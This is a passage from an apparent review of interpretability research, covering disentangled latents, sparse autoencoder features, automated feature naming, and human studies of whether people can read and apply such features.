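A value between "small" and "big" on the size latent could reasonably suggest a medium object. A value between "red" and "blue" on the colour latent might suggest purple, but the object could just as well be yellow or green. The words "red" and "blue" fit their own parts of the axis but don't tell a reader which colours lie between them. A person supplied the words, but nobody tested whether people could read the latents.

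*Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration* (Hristov, Angelov and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to relations between objects. One latent encodes left and right, and another encodes front and behind. The system can watch someone rearrange objects and describe the changes as a sequence of these relations, which a robot can then carry out. Pairs in which neither object is clearly to the left or right of the other get no label, so the user doesn't have to choose a word for an ambiguous arrangement.

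### Translating an existing network

All the methods so far shape a network while it is learning. Esser, Rombach and Ommer, in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, leave an existing network unchanged and train a second network $T$ to translate its latents. The translation has several parts:

$$T(z)=(\tilde z_0,\tilde z_1,\ldots,\tilde z_K)$$

Each part from $\tilde z_1$ to $\tilde z_K$ stands for one concept, and $\tilde z_0$ holds everything else. $T$ is reversible, so it loses no information. A researcher can change one concept, translate the result back, and let the original network continue from there.

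The concepts come from pairs of images that have something in common, such as two animals of the same species. For each pair, training encourages the matching part of the two translations to be correlated and all the other parts to be unrelated. If $F$ is the shared concept and $\sigma$ is the chosen strength of the correlation, the model for the second image is

$$\tilde z^b_F\sim\mathcal N\big(\sigma\tilde z^a_F,\,(1-\sigma^2)I\big),\qquad \tilde z^b_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I)\ \text{ for } k\neq F$$

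With $\sigma=0.9$, each number in the species part of the second translation should be 0.9 times its value in the first, give or take about 0.44. The numbers in the other parts should be no closer than for two random images. If the pairs also share something unintended, such as a background typical of the species, it can end up in the species part too.

Collecting enough pairs can be difficult, so Esser and colleagues also let a user define a concept with two sketches, for example one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer program redraws the training images in both styles to make the pairs.

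The researchers tested the translation by swapping parts between images. Combining the species from one photograph with the remaining part from another produced an animal of the first species looking the same way as the second animal. They also examined a network that classified coloured digits with about 97% accuracy. Its answers changed when they varied the digit part of the translation but hardly changed when they varied the colour part. This is good evidence that the classifier mostly ignores colour, because the researchers measured how each change affected the original network's output.

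The translated parts are much larger than single latents. For the digit classifier, the translation assigned 22 of the original representation's 64 numbers to the digit and 11 to colour. A person can use the label "colour" to find the colour information, but not to learn what each of the 11 numbers means. The translation fits block-wise alignment only if a person can also follow how the numbers change together, which the experiments did not test.

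Correlated concepts can also remain linked. In a version trained without concept pairs, Esser and colleagues found a direction for beards by comparing the average codes of faces with and without them. Moving along this direction also changed the person's apparent gender in three of the four examples shown, which they attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs. A reversible translation keeps all the information, but training still requires examples that show which parts can change separately.

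### Recovering only some of the concepts

*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, by Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, aims to recover concepts of interest rather than every factor behind the data. For example, someone who wants to know an object's size may not care whether the network also separates the camera angle from the wall colour. The paper formally defines a concept and proves that concepts can be identified from sufficiently diverse data. It supports the approach with experiments on synthetic data, language models, and CLIP, a model that connects images with text.

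This is a sensible goal for readability, since a person needs names only for the latents they will use. In a scene with 100 factors, a readable description of three could be enough, and the other 97 could stay mixed together. But an identifiable concept may differ from what a particular person means by "size", and finding out requires a test with that person.

### Swapping one skill at a time

Labels can specify what a latent should predict without specifying what should happen when someone changes it. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this with a method called SAIL. The researchers, at the Toyota Research Institute, wanted to describe racing drivers by six separate skills, including vehicle handling, gaze control and knowledge of driving technique. They collected 1,545 simulator laps from 95 people.

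SAIL gives each driver one list of numbers for all their laps and divides it into six slices, one for each skill. From this list, it predicts the driver's path by blending the typical paths of novices and experts. Another network predicts skill measurements from the predicted path, and training compares these predictions with real measurements from tasks that expert coaches helped choose. For example, a written test measures knowledge, and the sideways force in a cornering drill measures handling.

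Good drivers tend to be good at many things, so measurements alone may not show which slice should control which behaviour. SAIL therefore creates counterfactual examples, which are imaginary drivers made by replacing one slice of a driver's list with the same slice from another driver. If a novice gets an expert's gaze slice, the predicted gaze measurement should match the expert's. Like painting an apple, this swap breaks a correlation in the data, but only inside the model.

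Schrum and colleagues used three measures to see whether the slices matched their skills. Alignment compares how well a slice predicts its own measurements and the others. Targeted change measures whether a swap affects mainly the intended behaviour, and relative influence compares the effects of different slices on that behaviour. Higher is better for all three, and these are the racing results with their standard errors:

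| Model | Alignment | Targeted change | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.25 ± 0.79 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 2.11 ± 0.46 |
| SAIL without swaps | 1.24 ± 0.08 | 0.89 ± 0.10 | 1.76 ± 0.19 |
| Autoencoder trained on the measurements | 2.40 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 1.56 ± 0.28 |
| β-VAE | 1.12 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 1.86 ± 0.23 |

They conclude that the swaps are the main reason for the separation between skills and that direct supervision is not enough. The results only partly support this. Removing the swaps greatly reduced alignment, but the drops in the other two measures are smaller than the uncertainty. The version without swaps also seems, from its description, to have trained only on predicting behaviour. If so, it lost the skill measurements as well as the swaps, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

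The directly supervised autoencoder did clearly worse than SAIL on targeted change, but its alignment was only about one standard error lower. It differed from SAIL in other ways, such as describing each lap separately and not blending novice and expert paths. In a smaller test with 13 baseball players and additional synthetic data, its alignment was 0.72, almost the same as SAIL's 0.76. A fairer test would remove only the swaps from SAIL and keep everything else, including the measurements.

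Unlike most of these studies, this one compared its representation with a person's judgement. A professional coach rated the overall skill of 22 drivers whose data SAIL had not trained on, and the ratings correlated at 0.81 with an estimate of overall skill from the drivers' lists. This is good evidence that the lists contain information about skill, but it doesn't show that the six slices have the right names, because the comparison reduced each list to one number.

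Schrum and colleagues also used the lists to predict what instructors would tell drivers. The lists raised the weighted F1 score of these predictions from 0.541 to 0.595. Lap times alone raised it to 0.573, more than half of that improvement, so much of the benefit may come from knowing how good a driver is overall. Researchers could test the names directly by asking coaches to rate gaze and handling separately, then comparing each rating with all six slices.

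### What labels cost

Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching ten yes-or-no concepts could take up to 1,024 labelled examples with unaligned latents, but only about ten interventions with aligned ones. They assume that the concepts can change separately and that each combination of concepts has its own code.

If the codes are thoroughly scrambled, a person can't infer the code for "red, large and round" from the code for "red, small and round", and may need a labelled example of almost every combination. If the latents are aligned, changing one concept changes only its own latent, so a person can match the two by seeing which latent changes.

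The figure of 1,024 is a worst case. If each of ten latents is a different linear mixture of the ten concepts, without noise, the latents are not aligned, but eleven well-chosen labelled examples are enough to determine the mixtures. Träuble and colleagues similarly needed only 100 labels to separate two entangled factors much better, though not perfectly. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how complicated the map between latents and concepts is, as well as on whether the latents are aligned with the concepts.

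The two numbers also measure different things. An intervention needs two pictures that differ in exactly one concept, which may be much harder to obtain than one labelled photograph. Labelled pictures can be even more efficient when the latents are aligned, there is no noise, each concept has one latent, and the concepts can appear in any combination. Five pictures are then enough for ten concepts, as long as no two concepts have the same or exactly opposite patterns of yes and no across the pictures. The readings of each latent identify its concept and show whether its direction is reversed.

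None of these figures includes the labels needed to align the latents. GlanceNets and the most readable MNIST model in Ross and colleagues' study were both trained with labels. Alignment saves labels overall if many people can share the same latents and each person needs only a few examples to learn the latents' names.

### Whose labels to use

Sharing latents works only if people mean roughly the same thing by their words. Crowdworkers can supply many labels for everyday concepts such as "red", but Marconato and colleagues note that they are impractical for tasks that need expertise, such as medical diagnosis. Online collections and language models can supply labels for more subjects, but their vocabularies may lack a concept the user needs or contain words with several meanings.

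Labels from the actual user avoid this problem, but few users will label thousands of images. Marconato and colleagues suggest training the model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a few from the user. This can work if the general labels contain most of the information behind the user's concepts. For example, a model trained on many people's idea of "large" might need only a few examples to learn where a particular user draws the line. It would need many more for a word that depends on something the general labels never covered.

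A system's designers should ask the people who will read the latents. In the racing study, coaches helped choose the measurements, so the slices may suit a coach better than a learner. A learner who reads that their "control inputs" are weak might think this means how quickly they react, while the coach means how smoothly they steer. The learner could still use the coach's term once someone explained it, but the designers would have to know that it needed explaining.

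A system could save effort by asking the user only about the least aligned concepts. It would need to estimate alignment before the user has provided all the labels, which Marconato and colleagues describe as an open problem.

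## Whether people can read the sparse features of large models

Labelling concepts in advance works when there are six driving skills to separate, but a large model may use many thousands of concepts, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore usually leave the trained model unchanged, rewrite its activations as a long list of features, and try to name the features afterwards. They design the features so that only a few are active for any one input.

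### Why a few latents became thousands of features

A single number in a large model's activations often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it as hard to name as a mixed latent. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than its activations have numbers by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept.

Three concepts can share two numbers in this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose we measure each concept by how far the activations point along its direction. When only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. When two concepts are present, each with strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. When all three are present with that strength, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition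 therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. From a list of activations $e$, its encoder computes the features $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions $d_k$, one for each feature:

$$z=\sigma\big(W(e-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat e=b+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

Training learns the weights $W$, the offsets $b$ and $c$, and the directions, which all have length 1. In the basic version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

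$$\|e-\hat e\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the $K$ largest features.

The β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites had ten latents. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) represented each image patch with 12,288 features instead of the original 384 or 768 numbers.

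### What sparsity assumes

Features are independent if their values are statistically unrelated across a dataset, and sparse if only a few are active for any one input. Beaks and feathers usually appear in the same photographs, so features for them can't be independent, but they can still be sparse because most photographs contain neither.

A sparsity penalty can also favour some axes over others, which independence could not do for Gaussian latents. Suppose each input contains one of two concepts with strength 1, so its code is (1, 0) or (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, both numbers in each code have size 0.71. The rotated code holds the same information, but the penalty, which is the sum of these sizes, rises from 1 to 1.41, so training favours the unrotated code.

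The same penalty favours merging concepts that occur together. If a photograph contains a beak and feathers, each with strength 1, representing them with separate features gives a penalty of 2. If their directions are at right angles, a single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours one merged feature when beaks and feathers always appear together in the same proportion.

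Sparsity also suits concepts that are present in only some inputs, such as dogs in photographs, better than properties that are always present, such as an object's size or a photograph's brightness. Chiaburu and colleagues add that people may not recognise any of the features even when there are many of them, their directions are nearly perpendicular and few are active at once, which is the structure researchers usually aim for.

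### How a feature gets its name

Researchers usually name a feature by looking for what the examples that activate it most strongly have in common. A person can do this, but when there are thousands of features, researchers mostly use a language model. Bills and colleagues introduced an automated version of this method for language models in 2023, including a test of the names, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images.

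Each of the ten images that activate a feature most strongly is divided into a 4-by-4 grid, and a captioning model describes every square. The language model Gemma receives the captions for five of the images, along with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemma then suggests what the feature responds to.

To test the name, Gemma uses it to predict the feature's activation in 160 new squares from the other five strong images and five random ones. Gemma receives only the squares' captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the squares show.

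Gemma labeled one feature "green vegetation", and this name scored 0.76. But one of the squares it used to choose the name had a caption describing a blue and white sky, and that square had an activation of 6, the same as a square showing a leaf. The caption may have missed some leaves, but if it was accurate, "green vegetation" describes only part of what the feature responds to.

### Why a plausible name can fail

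The examples that activate a feature most strongly may leave out other things that also activate it. Suppose a feature responds to thin dark lines. In a collection of bird photographs, its strongest examples may all show branches, so "branches" is a reasonable name. But the feature would also respond to a photograph of a bird on a cable, which would show that the name is too narrow.

Suppose the test has ten squares. Five show branches and have an activation of 9, which the name correctly predicts. The name predicts 0 for the other five. If two of these show cables with an activation of 8 and three have an activation of 0, the correlation is still 0.72. If four show cables, it falls to 0.50. A name can therefore score well despite some serious errors, and its score depends on which squares are in the test.

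The test can also miss rare exceptions. If 1% of squares contain a cable, 80 independently sampled squares have about a 45% chance of containing none. Squares from the same photograph are not independent, so the chance of missing the cables is probably higher with only five random photographs.

Most names scored much lower than "green vegetation". Chiaburu and colleagues tested three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each on nine combinations of a dataset and an image network:

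| Sparse autoencoder | Active features per patch | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 6,150 | 0.26 | 0.15–0.35 |
| Keeps the largest 20% | about 2,400 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.35 | 0.28–0.43 |

The matching pursuit version picks features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains what the earlier ones did not. Only this version had few active features. The basic version had about half of its features active, so its results are weak evidence about sparse features. But activating fewer features did not always help, since the version that kept 20% of features scored lower than the basic one.

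A low score doesn't prove that a feature is unreadable, because the captions or the language model may have caused it. For the same set of features, the average score rose from 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.35 with the best one.

Sparse features had some advantage over the original activations. In the final layer of one network, they scored 0.35 on average, against 0.28 for the original activations. But the original activations scored slightly higher on a different measure, based on how similar a feature's activating images are, at 0.060 against 0.050. The two measures did not appear to be correlated across all 27 combinations.

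### Which words people prefer

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, question whether models need thousands of extra features. Their method, CEDAR, keeps the original number of dimensions and rotates them. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a vision–language model describes images and text. CEDAR learns a rotation $U$ that makes this reconstruction as accurate as possible:

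$$\hat e=U^{-1}\,\Pi_k\big(U(e-b)\big)+b$$

Here $b$ is the average embedding, and $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. A rotation preserves distances, so CEDAR can reduce the error only by concentrating each image's information in a few coordinates. Each coordinate is named after the word whose embedding has the closest direction.

In one comparison at the same reconstruction error, CEDAR used only about 11.5 of its 768 coordinates per image, while four sparse autoencoders with 6,144 features used between 4.2 and 27.3.

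Kubaty and colleagues ran three small studies:

- They showed 23 people eight images, each with two lists of five words. One list came from CEDAR and the other from a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, a recent version with features at several levels of detail. Participants more often preferred CEDAR's list.
- Another study asked 22 people to select the relevant words for eight images from a mixture of three words per method. They more often selected two or three of CEDAR's words, and none or one of the other method's.
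- The last study had 21 people rate how well three captions described each of ten images. Captions based on CEDAR's reduced embeddings were rated almost as highly as captions based on the full embeddings. Without the rotation, most captions from reduced embeddings received low ratings.

The first study measured preference and the other two measured how well words seemed to fit an image. None tested whether people understood a coordinate. Someone can see that "dog" fits a photograph of a dog without knowing whether the "dog" coordinate also responds to cats.

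A larger study has the same limitation. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) used language models to name sparse features of CLIP and filter out unsuitable names. They showed 39 volunteers images with a prediction and the concepts that supposedly explained it. The volunteers rated whether the concepts were visible features, described the image faithfully, and were causally related to the prediction. The full method got better ratings than one that used concepts a language model had suggested without seeing the images.

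In these ratings, the volunteers could judge only whether an explanation was plausible, not whether its concepts caused the prediction. The explanations also used the sparse features only indirectly, because after naming the features, Gong and colleagues described each image with the text embeddings of the names instead. One of these names, "an animal with a black-tipped tail", was among the top three reasons for classifying one image as a cock and another as a Tibetan terrier.

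### Predicting two features

Chiaburu and colleagues came closer to testing understanding by asking people to name features and then predict their activations. They chose two features of bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw the five images that activated each feature most strongly, with every square of each image marked 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation, and described what the feature responded to. They then predicted the score of every square in ten new images, five with strong activation and five chosen at random. The task took 25 minutes on average.

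Participants' predictions had the following average correlations with the true activations:

| Feature | People | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most participants recognised the branches and the water but found the predictions harder. One saw a clear difference between squares marked 0 and 1 but could not distinguish the higher scores. Another thought the branches feature might relate to the bird's habitat or its size. Someone can therefore find a suitable word for a feature and still be unsure when it will be active.

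The averages probably make sparse features look easier to read than they are. Of the 21 participants, the researchers excluded five who gave vague or missing explanations for both features. The features also seem unusually easy. Gemma's average score for features from the same autoencoder was 0.35, although that used the finer scale from 0 to 10.

The study also checked whether Gemma's scores can stand in for people's. Across 14 images, the two correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the automated score can replace human readers, because it comes from only two features and the interval is wide.

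### Finding the same part in a new image

The largest of these studies, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), tested concepts from a different kind of model, also called DisParQ. The model assigns each small region of an image to exactly one of 1,024 concepts, whereas several ordinary sparse features can be active in the same place. It uses at most 16 concepts per image. A separate code, the attribute, records how the concept looks in that image. If the concept is a wheel, for example, the attribute might describe the type of wheel.

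Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ with PIP-Net, which learns typical image parts, and CFM, a dictionary of sparse features with names taken from text. Each of 120 participants answered 42 questions without knowing which method each concept came from. In half the questions, they saw the image patches that best matched a concept and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. In the other half, they used similar examples to choose which of four regions in a new image matched the concept, or "none of the above".

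The ratings measured an impression of quality, while choosing a region tested whether people could apply the concept to a new case. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Method | All | Birds | Cars | Mixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |

The paper's main text gives 53% for CFM overall. Guessing among the four regions would be right 25% of the time. DisParQ's overall advantage over both other methods was statistically significant.

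For some datasets, people's ratings didn't match their accuracy. For birds, people rated DisParQ's concepts as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but they found the right region about equally well with both. For the mixed objects, they rated all three methods similarly low but were far more accurate with DisParQ. This is good evidence that ratings can't replace a test of what people can do with a concept.

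Even with DisParQ, people chose wrongly about three times in ten. They may also have chosen some regions just because those regions looked similar to the examples, as students did with still pictures in Ross and colleagues' study. The concepts tested were all among the four most important for a prediction, so the result may not apply to less important ones.

The comparison doesn't establish that exclusive concepts are easier to read than sparse features in general, because CFM used a different image network and the study included no ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on DisParQ's network. The study also didn't test the attributes. Removing them lowered DisParQ's classification accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, so someone reading only the concepts would miss information the model uses.

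### Whether features recur in another training run

If a feature is one of a language model's own concepts, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it too. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026) by training autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features and was trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

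Features that appear in only one run may still be readable. People can divide a city into postal districts or neighbourhoods, and both sets of names are useful. But the name of such a feature describes one way of dividing up the activations, which is weak evidence that the model itself uses the concept. The names people learn for one autoencoder may also be of little use for the next.

### Splitting and absorption

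The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. The second one broke a feature for "Einstein" into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Either description could be readable, and the better one depends on whether someone wants to know who a text is about or what the model associates with Einstein.

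DisParQ divides some concepts in a similar way. In close-up photographs of animals, it often finds separate concepts for the snout, eyes, ears and fur where the dataset has a single label, "head". The usual scores count this as an error, but a person might find the smaller parts just as easy to name.

Absorption is a more serious problem for naming. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that is active for words beginning with S but not for "short", because a more specific feature for "short" already includes that information. This happens because training penalizes active features. If the two pieces of information each have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the penalty is 2 for separate features and 1.41 for a combined feature.

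The name "begins with S" fits all the strongest examples of the general feature, but the feature is inactive on the word "short". Someone who relied on the name would wrongly conclude that "short" begins with another letter. Examples where the feature is active can't reveal this mistake, so a test has to include words that begin with S but don't activate the feature.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

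According to Chiaburu and colleagues, a 2024 study of a small language model found that each sparse feature tended to respond to fewer unrelated things than a component from older methods (principal or independent component analysis), especially in the early layers.

Sparse features do less well against methods that start from labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well different methods detect a given concept in a language model's activations. Using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept worked better than using sparse autoencoder features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on sparse features with classifiers trained on ordinary activations. The sparse features sometimes did better, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement,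 even when labels were scarce or unreliable.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply that these baselines need someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder might reveal a concept nobody thought to label, and the comparisons don't measure that benefit. But the comparisons do suggest that people who already know which concept they want should usually start with labelled examples.

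In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values instead of training them. The resulting features scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on automated tests of interpretability. A language model can therefore find a fairly good name for a feature even if training did not discover its direction, so a good name is weak evidence that the feature is a variable used by the model being studied.

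### Sparse features and the two conditions for a name

Sparse training doesn't guarantee D1, which requires each latent to depend on only one concept. A feature that merges beaks and feathers violates D1, and so does a feature for words beginning with S that doesn't activate on "short". Splitting a concept across several latents doesn't necessarily violate D1, because D1 allows more than one latent to depend on the same concept.

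None of the human studies tested D1 by changing one concept while keeping the others fixed. DisParQ's region task provides some relevant evidence because participants had to distinguish a concept from other parts of the same photograph. Chiaburu and colleagues' random images could also reveal unexpected responses. But many concepts, such as water and ducks, are correlated in ordinary photographs, so these photographs can't show which one a feature responds to.

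D2 requires a latent to rise or fall steadily with its concept. CEDAR's coordinates are hard to judge by this condition because they keep large negative values as well as positive ones. The word CEDAR assigns to a coordinate describes the positive direction, so it isn't clear how a reader should interpret a strongly negative value of "lure" or "printer".

Only Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to predict how active a feature would be, and their score doesn't separate judging how strongly a feature is active from judging whether it is active at all. Suppose the true values 0, 1 and 2 are equally common. A participant who can tell only whether the feature is active, and answers 0 for inactive squares and 1 for the rest, would still have a correlation of 0.87 with the true values. The participants' averages were 0.51 and 0.63, which is no clear evidence that they could read the features'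 strength. The study also didn't vary the amount of water or the number of branches while keeping the rest of the picture the same, which a direct test of D2 would require.
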